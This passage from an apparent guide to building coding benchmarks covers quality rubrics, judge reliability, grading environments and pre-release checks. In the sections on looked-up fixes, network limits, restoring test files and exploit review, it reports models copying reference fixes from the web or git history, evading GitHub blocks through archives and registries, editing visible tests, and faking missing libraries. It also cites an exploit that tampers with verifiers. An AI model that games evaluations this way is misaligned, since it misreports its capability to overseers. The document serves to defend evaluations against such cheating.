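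METR also helped the models by removing stray debugging files from their patches and asking reviewers to ignore missing tests. But the models had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and does not present the result as a limit on what models can do. All five models are also well behind the best models of late 2026. The study provides good evidence that passing SWE-bench's tests did not ensure that those models' patches would satisfy a maintainer, but little evidence of how large the gap is today.

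### How FrontierCode grades quality

FrontierCode replaces the maintainer's review with criteria that the maintainer writes in advance. The prompt includes the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style, much as a new contributor would find them, so a submission that ignores them fails to follow instructions. The `LOG_WARNING` prompt, for instance, includes instructions on how to format the code and where to register new tests.

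Lu and colleagues use a different method for each quality:

| Quality | Check |
|---|---|
| Correct behavior | Hidden tests, which a language model adapts to the submission for some complex tasks |
| No damage to existing code; clean build and style | A command, such as the project's style checker, must finish without an error |
| Useful tests | The tests that the model wrote must fail on the original code |
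| Limited scope | The patch must stay within limits on files, lines or places in a file |
| Readability and design | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion and gives a score, which must reach a threshold |

Running the model's own tests on the old code catches tests that always pass, but it can miss other weak tests. For example, a test that runs `backup --keep 2` and checks only that the exit code is zero fails on the old program, which rejects the unknown option, but would pass on a new program that accepts the option and ignores it. A task author could catch more weak tests by also running the model's tests on a few almost-correct solutions, which good tests should reject. The author also has to allow for regression tests, which are worth writing even though they pass on the old code.

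Scope limits are easy to check and give the same result every time, but the task author has to set them generously. The backup solution needs fewer than 20 new lines. A limit of 20 changed lines would reject a solution that also added tests and updated the manual, while a limit of 200 would still stop a model from rewriting the program. File limits would catch the kind of stray files that METR removed by hand. For finer control, a language model can check that the changes stay inside a particular function.

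These criteria can make a small task hard. Lu and colleagues chose to raise difficulty through quality requirements instead of larger patches, and they report that FrontierCode is harder for models than DeepSWE, even though FrontierCode's patches are smaller.

### How one failed blocker sets the score to zero

Each FrontierCode criterion has a weight, and the maintainer marks it as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a criterion that a patch must meet before the maintainer would merge it. Blockers include correctness and may include performance or scope. Non-blockers include criteria such as style and readability. A submission that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets.

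A rubric for the backup task might look like this:

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden tests pass | Yes | 40 |
| Old archives survive a failed write | Yes | 20 |
| The patch changes only the program, its tests and its manual | Yes | 10 |
| The submitted tests fail on the old code | No | 15 |
| The code reuses the project's existing pattern for archive names | No | 10 |
| The help text explains `--keep` | No | 5 |

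Suppose submission A satisfies the blockers but has poor tests and writes its own pattern for archive names. It earns 75 points out of 100. Submission B's only fault is that it reformats an unrelated file. It meets criteria worth 90 points, but that edit fails a blocker, so it scores zero.

Without the rule, a tidy, well-documented patch that failed the hidden tests could earn 60 points. But the rule also makes the choice of blockers more important than the weights. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a model's result is the mean of five runs. If three runs produce submissions like A and two produce submissions like B, the mean is 45 and the pass rate is 60%. With the same code, the mean would be 81 and the pass rate 100% if the maintainer had made the scope criterion a non-blocker.

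Version 1.1 also gives zero to runs that used the internet unfairly, such as by consulting a source that contains the solution. A zero can mean broken code, a stray edit or cheating, and the average alone does not show how often each occurred.

### Version 2.0 and its scores

Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. Its tasks now include security patches, come from 55% more repositories and have 43% more blockers. Compared with version 1.1, the average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines.

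Many of the new requirements concern what Cognition calls thoroughness. If the prompt reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighboring part, the model should fix both. An output test can check for the second fix, so thoroughness belongs with functional correctness, even though the prompt doesn't explicitly ask for that fix. A low score on version 2.0 may therefore reflect incomplete fixes as much as poor style.

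| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

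These are the October results, with each model at its best reasoning-effort setting. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from about 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

Adding blockers would by itself lower scores and widen the gap between models. Suppose a task goes from seven blockers to ten, an increase of 43%. A model that satisfies each blocker independently 95% of the time would see its pass rate fall from 70% to 60%, losing a seventh of its passes. At 85% per blocker, the pass rate would fall from 32% to 20%, a loss of more than a third. The larger size of the tasks probably also lowered scores, and the published averages don't show how much each change contributed.

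The scores are also easy to misread as pass rates. A score of 45.5% could mean that half of the runs passed and met 91% of the weighted criteria, or that 65% passed and met 70%. Cognition calculates a separate pass rate, but it also counts quality blockers, so neither number gives the share of submissions that worked regardless of quality.

### How reliable the reviewers are

FrontierCode 1.0 has 150 tasks and runs each model five times at every reasoning setting, which produces at least 750 patches per model. At ten minutes per patch, people would need at least 125 hours to review them. With a written rubric, people do most of the work at the start, and every model is judged by the same standard.

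A maintainer's review still reflects one person's standard, and such standards can vary considerably. METR's reviewers rejected 32% of the human patches that had already been merged. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so much of the disagreement was evidently about finishing touches. METR cannot say how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch, because the two from scikit-learn reviewed separate halves of the patches. Reviewers may also have rejected some patches because standards had changed or because they had forgotten the context.

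The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so it is unclear whether the project or the reviewer is strict. To check, a benchmark author can have two maintainers grade the same ten patches before finalizing the rubric, then drop any criterion on which they often disagree or make it a non-blocker.

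Language models that act as judges can disagree with themselves. As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues graded identical answers to 500 MCP-Atlas tasks twice, and the judge changed its verdict on 72, or 14.4%. What an author should do about this depends on how the errors are distributed:

- If every verdict has the same small chance of being a slip, that chance is about 7.8%, since 2 × 0.078 × 0.922 ≈ 0.144. Taking the majority of three verdicts would cut it to about 1.7%.
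- If 28.8% of the answers are borderline and the judge in effect tosses a coin on each, two verdicts will also differ 14.4% of the time. A majority of three coin tosses is still a coin toss, so the author has to write a clearer criterion.

The truth is probably a mixture. Grading a sample of submissions ten times each would show which answers are borderline.

Repeating a judgment does not help when the judge is consistently wrong. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that language models recognize and favor their own writing. A judge related to one of the models it grades may accept more of that model's poor code, and errors that differ between models can change the ranking. The order in which a judge reads two answers may also sway it. When a judge compares two patches, the benchmark's author can ask it twice, reversing the order the second time, and count the choice only if it stays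 the same.

Judge errors lower scores most when the criterion is a blocker. Suppose a language model judges a perfect patch on three criteria and wrongly fails it on each one 5% of the time. If all three are blockers, the patch scores zero in 14% of gradings, so its average score drops by 14 points. If they are non-blockers worth five points each, the average drops by 0.75 points. An author should therefore be reluctant to make anything a blocker if only a language model can check it. For a design fault serious enough to block a merge, it is worth looking for a mechanical check first, such as rebuilding the jsonschema program with a different logger.

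Lu and colleagues add a check on the rubric as a whole. Each author writes four solutions of different quality and adjusts the rubric until their scores are spread from 0 to 100%. Confirming that good patches pass and bad ones fail isn't enough, because two correct patches can deserve different scores.

### When to claim only functional correctness

METR says that a benchmark built from tests alone can still be useful for comparing models. The problem is how people describe the result. It may be accurate to say that a model's patches passed the functional tests on 60% of tasks, but saying that the model "resolved 60% of issues" suggests that the projects would have accepted its work.

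For some programs, correct output is enough. If a scientist wants a script to convert 200 files once and then delete it, readability hardly matters. The same may be true of code that a model will rewrite from a specification whenever the requirements change. The case for grading quality is strongest when people will maintain the code for years.

A benchmark should also measure only functional correctness if nobody with authority over the code has helped to write the quality criteria. Developers on different projects disagree about whether a small helper function makes code clearer or just longer. A general instruction to "reward clean code" leaves that decision to the language model grading the submission, so the score partly measures how well the code matches that model's preferences.

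Where maintainers have written good criteria, it seems best to report correctness and quality separately. In the backup example, a benchmark could report the share of submissions that pass the hidden tests, then the share that also satisfy the maintainer's other blockers. A reader who only needs working software can use the first number. There is a precedent in τ²-bench, which includes written assertions that a language model must judge but does not count them towards the reward in any airline or banking task.

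Claims about crash safety and security need to be even narrower. The test with the file-size limit supports the claim that a failed write does not destroy old backups, but not the broader claim that the program is crash-safe. Similarly, a benchmark that tests for shell injection does not establish that the code is secure against other attacks.

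## Building the grading environment

A verifier that tests the right behavior can still return the wrong grade if its environment lacks enough memory or the right libraries and data files, or if the grading software misreads the test results. The model also works in this environment, often for hours, and may find the answer there or change something the tests depend on. Dan and colleagues found all of these problems in SWE-Bench Pro and changed the shared grading software for every task.

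### Tests that crash or never run

For the Go projects in SWE-Bench Pro, the verifier ran every test in the repository, although only a few counted towards the grade. Some runs ran out of memory or time, so correct submissions failed. Dan and colleagues removed these failures by running only the packages that contain graded tests, a change that affected 253 tasks.

Some Python tasks had a similar problem with a plugin that splits tests among parallel workers. When the number of workers was set automatically, the plugin started up to 128 for a small test file and crashed with the message "no tests ran". The automatic number depends on the machine's processors, so a task can work on its author's laptop and fail on a large server. Dan and colleagues limited the plugin to four workers.

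Missing software can make a task impossible. One test in a task from the repository teleport needs SoftHSM, a program that imitates a hardware security device. The image (the saved file system from which each container starts) didn't include it, so the test software skipped the test and the verifier counted the skip as a failure. In another task, a fixture (a file of test data) had lost its Windows-style line endings, and even the reference solution failed until Dan and colleagues restored them. They also audited the tasks for tests that read fixtures nobody had created.

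In 16 tasks, the fail-to-pass list named a whole file instead of individual tests, so a submission failed if any test in that file failed, even an unrelated one. If a file has 30 tests and each one fails by chance 1% of the time, a correct submission fails 26% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.26).

### Test results that the software misreads

Most test programs print a log for people to read, and the grading software must extract each test's name and result from it. Errors in this step caused the misread SWE-bench logs mentioned earlier. Django can print a test's name on one line and its description and result on the next. Yu, Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-bench's parser read only the second line, so it recorded one test under the name "Regression for #9362". Because the parser stores results by name, if two tests have the same description, the later result replaces the earlier one, which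 can hide a failure. A corrected parser changed the recorded tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-Bench Pro's parser for Jest, a JavaScript test program, cut off each test's title at the first parenthesis, so "keeps archives (N = 1)" and "keeps archives (N = 2)" would both become "keeps archives". It also assigned some tests to the wrong file and dropped failures, which affected 47 tasks. A dropped failure can make wrong code pass.

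Some logs are impossible to parse reliably. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which extends the SWE-bench format to other languages, describes Java projects whose parallel tests write to the log at the same time, with nothing to mark where one test's output ends. Other tests have names that include the time or a random suffix, so they never match the names recorded earlier.

A task author can avoid most of this by having the test program write a structured report. Datacurve made this change in version 1.1 of DeepSWE. The report lists every graded test by name and status, so a test that never ran shows up as missing.

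### Hidden tests that collide with a model's edits

One SWE-Bench Pro task requires the model to replace an old setting in flipt. Every correct solution also updates a fixture that lists all the settings. The hidden tests include a patch that changes the same fixture, and a patch cannot be applied if the lines it was written against have changed. The old verifier left the model's version of the fixture in place, so the hidden tests could not be installed and correct submissions failed.

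Conflicts of this kind caused a total of 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. The repaired verifier first restores every file that the hidden test patch changes, and no run has failed this way since.

Leftover files can also make the tests run the wrong code. Python keeps compiled copies of source files and reuses a copy if the source file's size and timestamp still match. In some runs, a model used git to set its changes aside and bring them back, which left compiled copies of the old code that still matched, so the tests ran the old code. The verifier now starts by deleting all compiled copies.

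The scaffold can cause such faults too. Two scaffolds that Dan and colleagues tried supplied a copy of Node (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) that differed from the one used for grading. In 13 runs, the model rebuilt a module with the scaffold's copy, and the tests crashed when they loaded that module.

### Memory and time limits

For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource limits. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the resources listed for the task and stopped it as soon as it used more, so a brief peak in memory use could end a run. Under this setting, 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors. Without a limit, 0.5% did, and the model's score was 6 points higher.

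Only part of this gain came from removing errors. When the limit was three times the listed resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the score hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit entirely raised the score by almost 4 points but reduced errors by only 1.6 points. The extra memory let the model use approaches that had been impossible before, such as installing large libraries. A tight limit therefore favors models that happen to choose methods that use few resources.

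Anthropic recommends specifying, for each task, both the memory a container is guaranteed and a higher limit at which it is stopped. The two should be close enough that scores at either level differ by no more than chance. When the limits on Terminal-Bench tasks were too tight, Buchanan and colleagues generally raised them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and verifier needed.

Time limits can distort comparisons even more. Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2. Most of this gap disappeared when they made the time limit 32 times as long, so the original gap mainly reflected speed. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives every task eight hours, a limit that the strongest models rarely reach.

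### Fixes that models look up

A model that can reach the internet or a project's later history may find the fix instead of working it out. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination. Unlike contamination from training, it can affect tasks newer than the model.

Looking up the fix seemed rare in 2025. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* reports that looked-up code led to a successful solution in at least 0.1% of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified runs. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a later study by the coding company Cursor, found a far higher rate for Claude Opus 4.8. Jain had a language model review 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs. In 57% of them, Opus found the accepted pull request or the corrected file on the web. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's own history, because the image contained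 commits made after the task's starting point. Overall, 63% of the passing runs had retrieved the fix.

A model that copies a fix might have been able to write one itself. Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114 (32%). In Jain's study, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% when the later history and most of the internet were unavailable. With access to them, Opus had passed about 55% of all tasks using a retrieved fix (0.63 × 0.871), so roughly a quarter of those passes seem to have depended on retrieval.

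Some of the 114 failures may be due to chance, since a model that passes a task once can fail it on the next attempt. Dan and colleagues also cite a result that can be used to estimate the effect of chance, from SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair of the same benchmark. When its developers blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. If blocking had made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal. Chance therefore explains roughly 15 of the 186 new failures, and blocking probably caused the other 170 or so.

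Looking up fixes can also reverse the ranking of two models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort setting scored 79.5% in Jain's ordinary environment, ahead of Opus 4.6 at its highest setting with 76.3%. In the restricted environment, Opus 4.8 scored 74.4% and Opus 4.6 scored 76.1%.

### Removing later history

The first defense is to delete every commit made after the task's starting point. Epoch AI removes all history later than the original issue. Jain goes further and gives the model a new repository with a single commit. A single commit is easier to check, but it removes the record of why earlier developers wrote the code as they did, which a human contributor could read.

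Partial deletion of a repository's history is easy to get wrong. According to *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin), SWE-bench Multilingual removed other branches but left tags, which are named pointers to particular commits and can keep later code available. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes an environment that moves the original history to a hidden folder and restores it for grading. Keeping that history outside the model's container would be safer.

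Installed software can also reveal that a fix exists. One task in Jain's study concerned a bug in jq, a program for processing JSON, but the image had a copy of jq installed that already included the fix. When the model could not reproduce the bug with that copy, it inferred that the bug had been fixed and began to look for the fix.

Tasks written from scratch are less exposed, but a project may later add the same feature. When Datacurve began deleting later history in DeepSWE 1.1, it also searched the projects for changes similar to its tasks and found none as of June 5, 2026.

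### Limiting the network

Deleting a repository's later history does not remove copies of the fix from the internet. After Adams and colleagues at the AI company Poolside removed that history, a model in training looked for the fix on GitHub. When GitHub was blocked, it tried web archives and package registries, the sites from which programmers install libraries.

A list of blocked sites therefore has to include every site that might hold the fix. CAIS blocks GitHub's main addresses and warns that its measures may not be comprehensive. Dan and colleagues instead permit only one address, the server that runs the model. They also disable web tools that run outside the container, because the container's network rules don't affect them. The new rules prevented the access seen with the network open, when 32 of Opus 5's 642 runs contacted code-hosting sites and 25 downloaded the task's own repository.

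These restrictions also hinder ordinary work. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that models mostly used the internet to install packages, which is normal in software work. Jain permits access to selected package registries for this reason, but calls it a "best-effort" control. A registry may also carry a later release of the project the model is working on, and CAISI found a model that installed one to read the corrected code.

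CAISI now runs coding benchmarks fully offline. An author who wants to do the same should install every library a reasonable solution might need when building the image, and tell the model in the prompt that it has no network access. Otherwise, models will lose points for choosing a sensible library that isn't installed.

The scaffold and the verifier may need the network even if the model doesn't. Datacurve found that Harbor's offline setting also blocked calls to the model, so the company built a version with a list of permitted addresses for each scaffold. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 32 tasks download libraries during testing. Dan and colleagues close the network while the model works and reopen it for grading. This keeps those tasks usable, but their grades still depend on outside sites, and submitted code can reach the internet while the tests run. Storing the downloads in advance would solve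 both problems.

Some tasks require internet access. One Terminal-Bench task, for example, requires the model to download a video. Looking up how others solved a similar problem is also a useful engineering skill. But scores are comparable only if all evaluators use the same access rules. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access, but found from other evaluators' published run records that they had run it offline.

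### Keeping tests and answers out of the image

A model without internet access can still read everything in its container. Bercovich warns that the model can generally access files copied in while the image is being built, so the tests should be added only after it has finished. The same applies to the reference solution and any stored answers. Configuration files need checking too, since CAISI once found the answer to a cybersecurity task in one.

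An author can check for such leaks by starting the container in exactly the state the model would receive it, then searching it for the names of hidden tests and distinctive lines of the reference solution. A search for exact text will miss an answer in another form, such as a compiled program built from the corrected code.

### Restoring test files and grading in a fresh container

Models sometimes edit the tests they can see. CAISI found such edits in its SWE-bench Verified runs, but none succeeded because the grading software restores the test files before grading. Restoring too many files can cause the grader to reject correct solutions. Six reference solutions in SWE-Bench Pro V2 legitimately change fixtures, so Dan and colleagues had to exempt those files from being restored.

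Restoring the tests doesn't undo changes to installed programs or libraries. If the verifier runs in the container the model has just used, such changes can affect the grade. Dan and colleagues therefore save the model's changes to the repository as a patch and apply it in a new container made from the original image. For the backup task, the steps might look like this:

```sh
# In the model's container, after it has finished
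cd /app
git add -A
git diff --cached --binary "$BASE" > /out/submission.patch

# In a new container made from the same image
cd /app
git apply --allow-empty /in/submission.patch
rm -rf tests && git checkout "$BASE" -- tests
cp /in/test_keep.py tests/
pytest tests --junitxml=/out/report.xml
```

The first part saves every change since `BASE`, the starting commit, whether or not the model committed it. The second part discards the model's changes to the test folder, adds the hidden tests and writes a structured report. The image must install `backup` so that it runs directly from `/app`. If the image installed a separate copy, the tests would run the old program regardless of the patch.

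In SWE-Bench Pro V2, some models that could not download a library made a fake one outside the patch, so their submissions passed in the original container but failed in the new one. When the two grades disagree, Dan and colleagues grade the patch twice more in new containers and use the majority of the three new-container results, which reduces the effect of flaky tests.

A patch can also leave out legitimate work. The script above omits any new file that the project's ignore rules exclude, so the task author should check that no reasonable solution needs one. For many command-line tasks, a patch cannot contain the result. If the task is to install Windows XP in an emulator, for example, the verifier has to inspect the running system. For such tasks, Bercovich recommends that the tests at least use a clean copy of any supplied code that the model was not supposed to change.

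A fresh container also accepts everything in the patch, including any imitation of a missing library. To find such imitations, Dan and colleagues check patches for redirected dependencies, checksums of libraries that the image doesn't contain, and large new folders that resemble outside software. These checks can miss a well-disguised imitation. A solution written in good faith may also include a small replacement for a library that couldn't be installed, so a person has to decide whether the prompt allows it.

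None of these measures affects what a model learned in training, so some of the 237 passes that remained after GitHub was blocked may have come from memory.

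## Checking a task before release

Once the environment works, the author can run all the parts of the task together and look for faults before anyone relies on its scores. Many authors have skipped this step. *How Should We Build A Benchmark?* (Cao, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 coding benchmarks released between 2014 and 2024 and found that about 70% had no quality assurance. People checked tasks by hand in 22.6% of the benchmarks and ran the code as a check in only 2.2%.

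### Seven checks in order

The cheapest checks come first. The first five need no AI model, and they remove faults that would waste a reviewer's time later.

| Check | Pass condition | What it detects | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the reference solution | It gets full marks in a fresh container | Broken environments, impossible tests | Every other correct solution |
| 2. Run a no-op | It fails because the requested behavior is missing | Verifiers that accept anything | Work that is nearly right |
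| 3. Repeat the runs | The verdicts never change | Flaky tests | Rare flakiness, and tests that are wrong every time |
| 4. Run near-misses | Each one fails on the test that its fault should trigger | Gaps in the tests | Mistakes the author didn't think of |
| 5. Run equivalents | Each one passes | Tests that demand one implementation | Designs the author didn't think of |
| 6. Have capable models attempt the task | The author has read every run and agrees with its verdict | Unexpected readings, solutions and shortcuts | Mistakes these models don't make |
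| 7. Have independent people review it | They can trace every test to the prompt or the repository | Unclear prompts, unrealistic tasks | Faults that the reviewers also overlook |

Any change to the prompt, tests or environment sends the task back to the first check, because a repair can break something that worked.

A no-op, a submission that changes nothing, must fail because the requested work is missing. If the `backup` command is missing from the image, even a perfect solution fails every test. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) presents 110 tasks in which a model adds a missing feature to a project built with Unreal Engine, a toolkit for making video games. The unfinished project must compile and then fail on the removed behavior. A failure caused only by a broken test file does not count.

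Three runs are convenient for the third check, and they were enough for Zhang and colleagues to find three unstable reference solutions in DeepSWE. But three runs miss most tests that fail only occasionally. A test that fails at random 5% of the time must be run 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Few authors will run a task 59 times, and changing the conditions may reveal more than extra repetition. In GameEngineBench, two reference runs failed because one test was sensitive to machine load, and both passed when La and colleagues repeated them on an idle machine. Testing only on an idle machine will miss such a fault, so some of the repeats should run in parallel on a busy machine.

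### The five Veritas gates

Zhang and colleagues needed official verdicts they could trust, because their Veritas experiment used them to judge the generated verifiers. For each task, they built a set of test submissions, which they call candidates, and used the task only if it passed a series of gates:

- **G1:** The verifier accepts the reference solution in the environment at hand.
- **G2:** The verifier accepts some candidates and rejects others, which rules out one that always gives the same answer.
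- **G3:** If someone deletes one check from the verifier, the verdict on at least one candidate changes.
- **G4:** When a verdict contradicts the expected one, a person decides whether the candidate or the verifier is wrong. Nobody may simply drop the candidate.
- **G5:** Three runs give the same verdicts.

G3 tests the candidates. For example, one assertion in the backup verifier checks that unrelated files remain intact. If the author deletes it and every candidate still gets the same verdict, no candidate's verdict depends on that assertion, and the author should add a candidate that damages an unrelated file.

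G3 can't detect a check that is missing from the verifier. The first backup verifiers had no test for a failed write, and deleting their other checks would not have exposed this gap. To find such gaps, the author has to go through the prompt and, for each requirement, write a candidate that breaks it.

Zhang and colleagues ran all five gates on τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only G1, G2 and G4 on Terminal-Bench and TB-Science. They describe passing the gates as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy verdict. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, the gold patch was the only correct candidate, so the pylint task could pass all five gates even though its tests import a function that does not appear in the prompt.

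### Making near-misses and equivalents

Most candidates can be derived mechanically from the reference solution. Zhang and colleagues create a near-miss by dropping a step or changing a value to a neighboring one, and an equivalent by adding something harmless, such as an extra read-only call. If the solution is a script that produces files, they cut the script short or damage a file, for example by multiplying its first number by 1.1 or deleting a record.

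The table below applies this to the version of the backup task with labeled archives. The newest of the old archives in the test folder is `albums-20200104-120000.tar.gz`, and the verifier includes the test that interrupts a write.

| Candidate | How the author makes it | Expected verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | No change | Pass | All tests pass |
| No-op | Leave the program as it was | Fail | `--keep 2` gives an error |
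| Keeps N + 1 archives | Change `[:-keep]` to `[:-(keep + 1)]` | Fail | `--keep 1` leaves two archives |
| Sorts by the whole name | Change the sort key | Fail | `--keep 2` deletes the `albums` archive |
| Treats every `.tar.gz` file as an archive | Loosen the name pattern | Fail | `--keep 1` keeps `accounts.tar.gz` and deletes the new archive |
| Accepts any whole number | Drop the check that N is at least 1 | Fail | `--keep 0` reports success |
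| Deletes before writing | Swap two steps | Fail | A failed write destroys the old archives |
| Prints the name of each deleted file | Add a harmless line | Pass | All tests pass |
| Picks the archives to delete before writing the new one, then deletes them afterwards | Rewrite the solution by hand | Pass | All tests pass |

The expected verdicts have to come from the prompt, and the author should write them down before running anything. In the original backup task, every archive name begins with `backup-`, so a candidate that sorts by the whole name is correct and should pass.

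Some mechanical changes to a solution don't break anything. For example, changing `n < 1` to `n <= 0` has no effect because `n` is a whole number. Of the 44 altered solutions that Terminal-Bench's tests accepted, 15 were effectively equivalent to the reference. In those 15, Zhang and colleagues had removed only things like printed messages or a check that a file exists.

The rewritten solution in the last row is a better test of a verifier than the one with an extra printed line. Adding a line leaves the reference solution's design intact, so only an unusually strict verifier would reject the result. None of the τ²-bench verifiers rejected an equivalent solution, but that is weak evidence that they are fair, because those solutions barely differed from the reference.

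If a verifier allows a margin of error, the author should try values just inside and just outside it. The language model that grades MCP-Atlas has instructions to accept numbers within 5% of the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested it with numbers that were 4% and 6% off. It wrongly failed the 4% ones on 100 of the 500 tasks and wrongly passed the 6% ones on 40. It also rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks.

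### GameEngineBench's deliberately wrong solutions

An author can estimate how sensitive a verifier is by running it on enough near-misses. La and colleagues produced 567 faulty copies of the reference solutions to 72 tasks, with one deliberate fault in each copy. Language models helped draft the faults, and reviewers kept only copies that were valid and actually wrong. The hidden tests rejected 550 of them (97.0%). Most of the other 17 passed because an assertion or a test input did not distinguish them from the reference.

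The faults included errors inside a single function, work done at the wrong time and functions that did nothing. Some appeared only when the game ran over a network, where the server and each player's program hold separate copies of the game. La and colleagues report 87 wrong solutions that failed only the tests that check a connected player's copy. Without those tests, the verifiers would have rejected 82% of the wrong solutions (463 of 567).

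La and colleagues call the 97% an upper bound because they had used the same wrong solutions to find and repair weak tests. A task author can get a less biased estimate by setting some near-misses aside and running them only after the tests are final. Even that estimate would not be a false acceptance rate for real submissions, since models may make mistakes that the near-misses don't include.

Testing with wrong solutions also can't show whether the tests reject correct ones. To check for such false rejections, La and colleagues had two game developers review 195 submissions from models, and the developers upheld every verdict. If the submissions were independent, this would put the error rate below about 1.5%. But they came from only 39 tasks, and a bad test tends to affect every submission to its task. Even if about 7% of tasks had a bad test, a sample of 39 tasks would still have a 5%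 chance of including none of them (0.926³⁹ ≈ 0.05).

Both experts reviewed 30 of the submissions and initially disagreed on three. They traced the disagreements to ambiguous specifications and uncertainty about how to interpret the behavior, so some prompts can probably still be read in more than one way.

### Reading failed rollouts

Bercovich runs models in batches of five and looks for what the failures have in common. Five failures out of five don't show that a task is impossible, since a model that succeeds 30% of the time fails all five attempts 17% of the time. For each failure, the author can ask these questions in order:

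1. Does the reference solution pass in the same environment? If it doesn't, the environment may be at fault.
2. When somebody runs the submission by hand, does it do what the prompt asks? If it does, the verifier is wrong to reject it.
3. If it doesn't, could a competent engineer have read the prompt the way the model did? If so, the prompt needs work.
4. If none of these explains the failure, the model made a mistake.

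Failures on the backup task might look like this:

| What the author finds | Where the fault lies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The container's clock is set to 1970, so the new archive looks like the oldest and the program deletes it | Environment | Correct the clock and repeat every run |
| The command works, but a test imports `prune` | Verifier | Test the command instead |
| The program keeps N archives for each label | Probably the prompt | Say that N covers all labels together |
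| The program sorts by the whole name | Model | Leave the task alone |

The third case is debatable. The prompt's wording, "the N newest archives in the destination folder", literally means N archives in total. But someone who keeps archives of photo albums and documents in one folder might well want N of each. If several models implement the second reading, adding a few words to the prompt is easier than defending it.

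Sometimes a task's prompt contradicts its verifier. One prompt in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (2026) specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests required Spark SQL, a different database language. The maintainers rewrote the task to use PostgreSQL throughout.

A model may also find a solution that the task author didn't anticipate. Anthropic describes a τ²-bench flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better result, but the verifier marked the attempt as a failure. Counting this against the model would be misleading. The author could close the loophole or accept the outcome.

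Models often give up as well. The UK's AI Security Institute found that several agents frequently abandoned difficult tasks, and about 30% of their messages said something like "the task can't be solved with the information provided". A task author who sees this should first check whether the model is right. The institute also found that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call in every turn. Such a failure may reflect how well the model works with the scaffold more than how well it programs.

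Bercovich also suggests adding the signatures of the hidden tests to the prompt to see whether models do better than expected. The aim is to find tasks that models can cheat on, but a large improvement could also mean that the prompt left out something the tests require.

Before seeing any results, authors should decide which kinds of failure they will rerun. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark about repairing broken server software, repeated only runs that failed because of the infrastructure or scaffold, and counted timeouts as failures. Looser rules can raise scores considerably. If a model passes 60% of its runs and someone reruns half of the failures because they look odd, its score rises to 72% on average.

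### Review at FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench

Lu and colleagues describe how FrontierCode's task writers test their own grading. The writer first acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution. The writer then creates a valid solution that differs from the reference. If it fails, the grading is too rigid. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for other ways to cheat.

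The four solutions come next, and their scores should spread from 0 to 100%. An experienced contributor reviews the task over several rounds, and a Cognition researcher joins for the final review. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair.

Terminal-Bench 3.0 relies more on automation. Contributors seek a maintainer's approval for an idea before building it. When they submit the finished task, a script checks its files and settings, and a language model scores it against 35 criteria. The system then confirms that the environment builds, that the reference solution passes and that doing nothing fails. A maintainer reviews the task only after it passes these automated checks. Models, including some that try to cheat, then attempt the task, and another automated process looks for exploits and closes them.

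The cheating runs test for exploits, which ordinary near-misses can fail to reveal. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It worked because the verifiers ran their tests in a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and accepted the output as valid. Bercovich cites an audit of five public command-line benchmarks, which found that more than 15% of the tasks could be exploited.

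People spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, according to the LessWrong post *every benchmark is broken*. FrontierCode's figure of 40 hours per task is not directly comparable because it includes the time spent writing the task.

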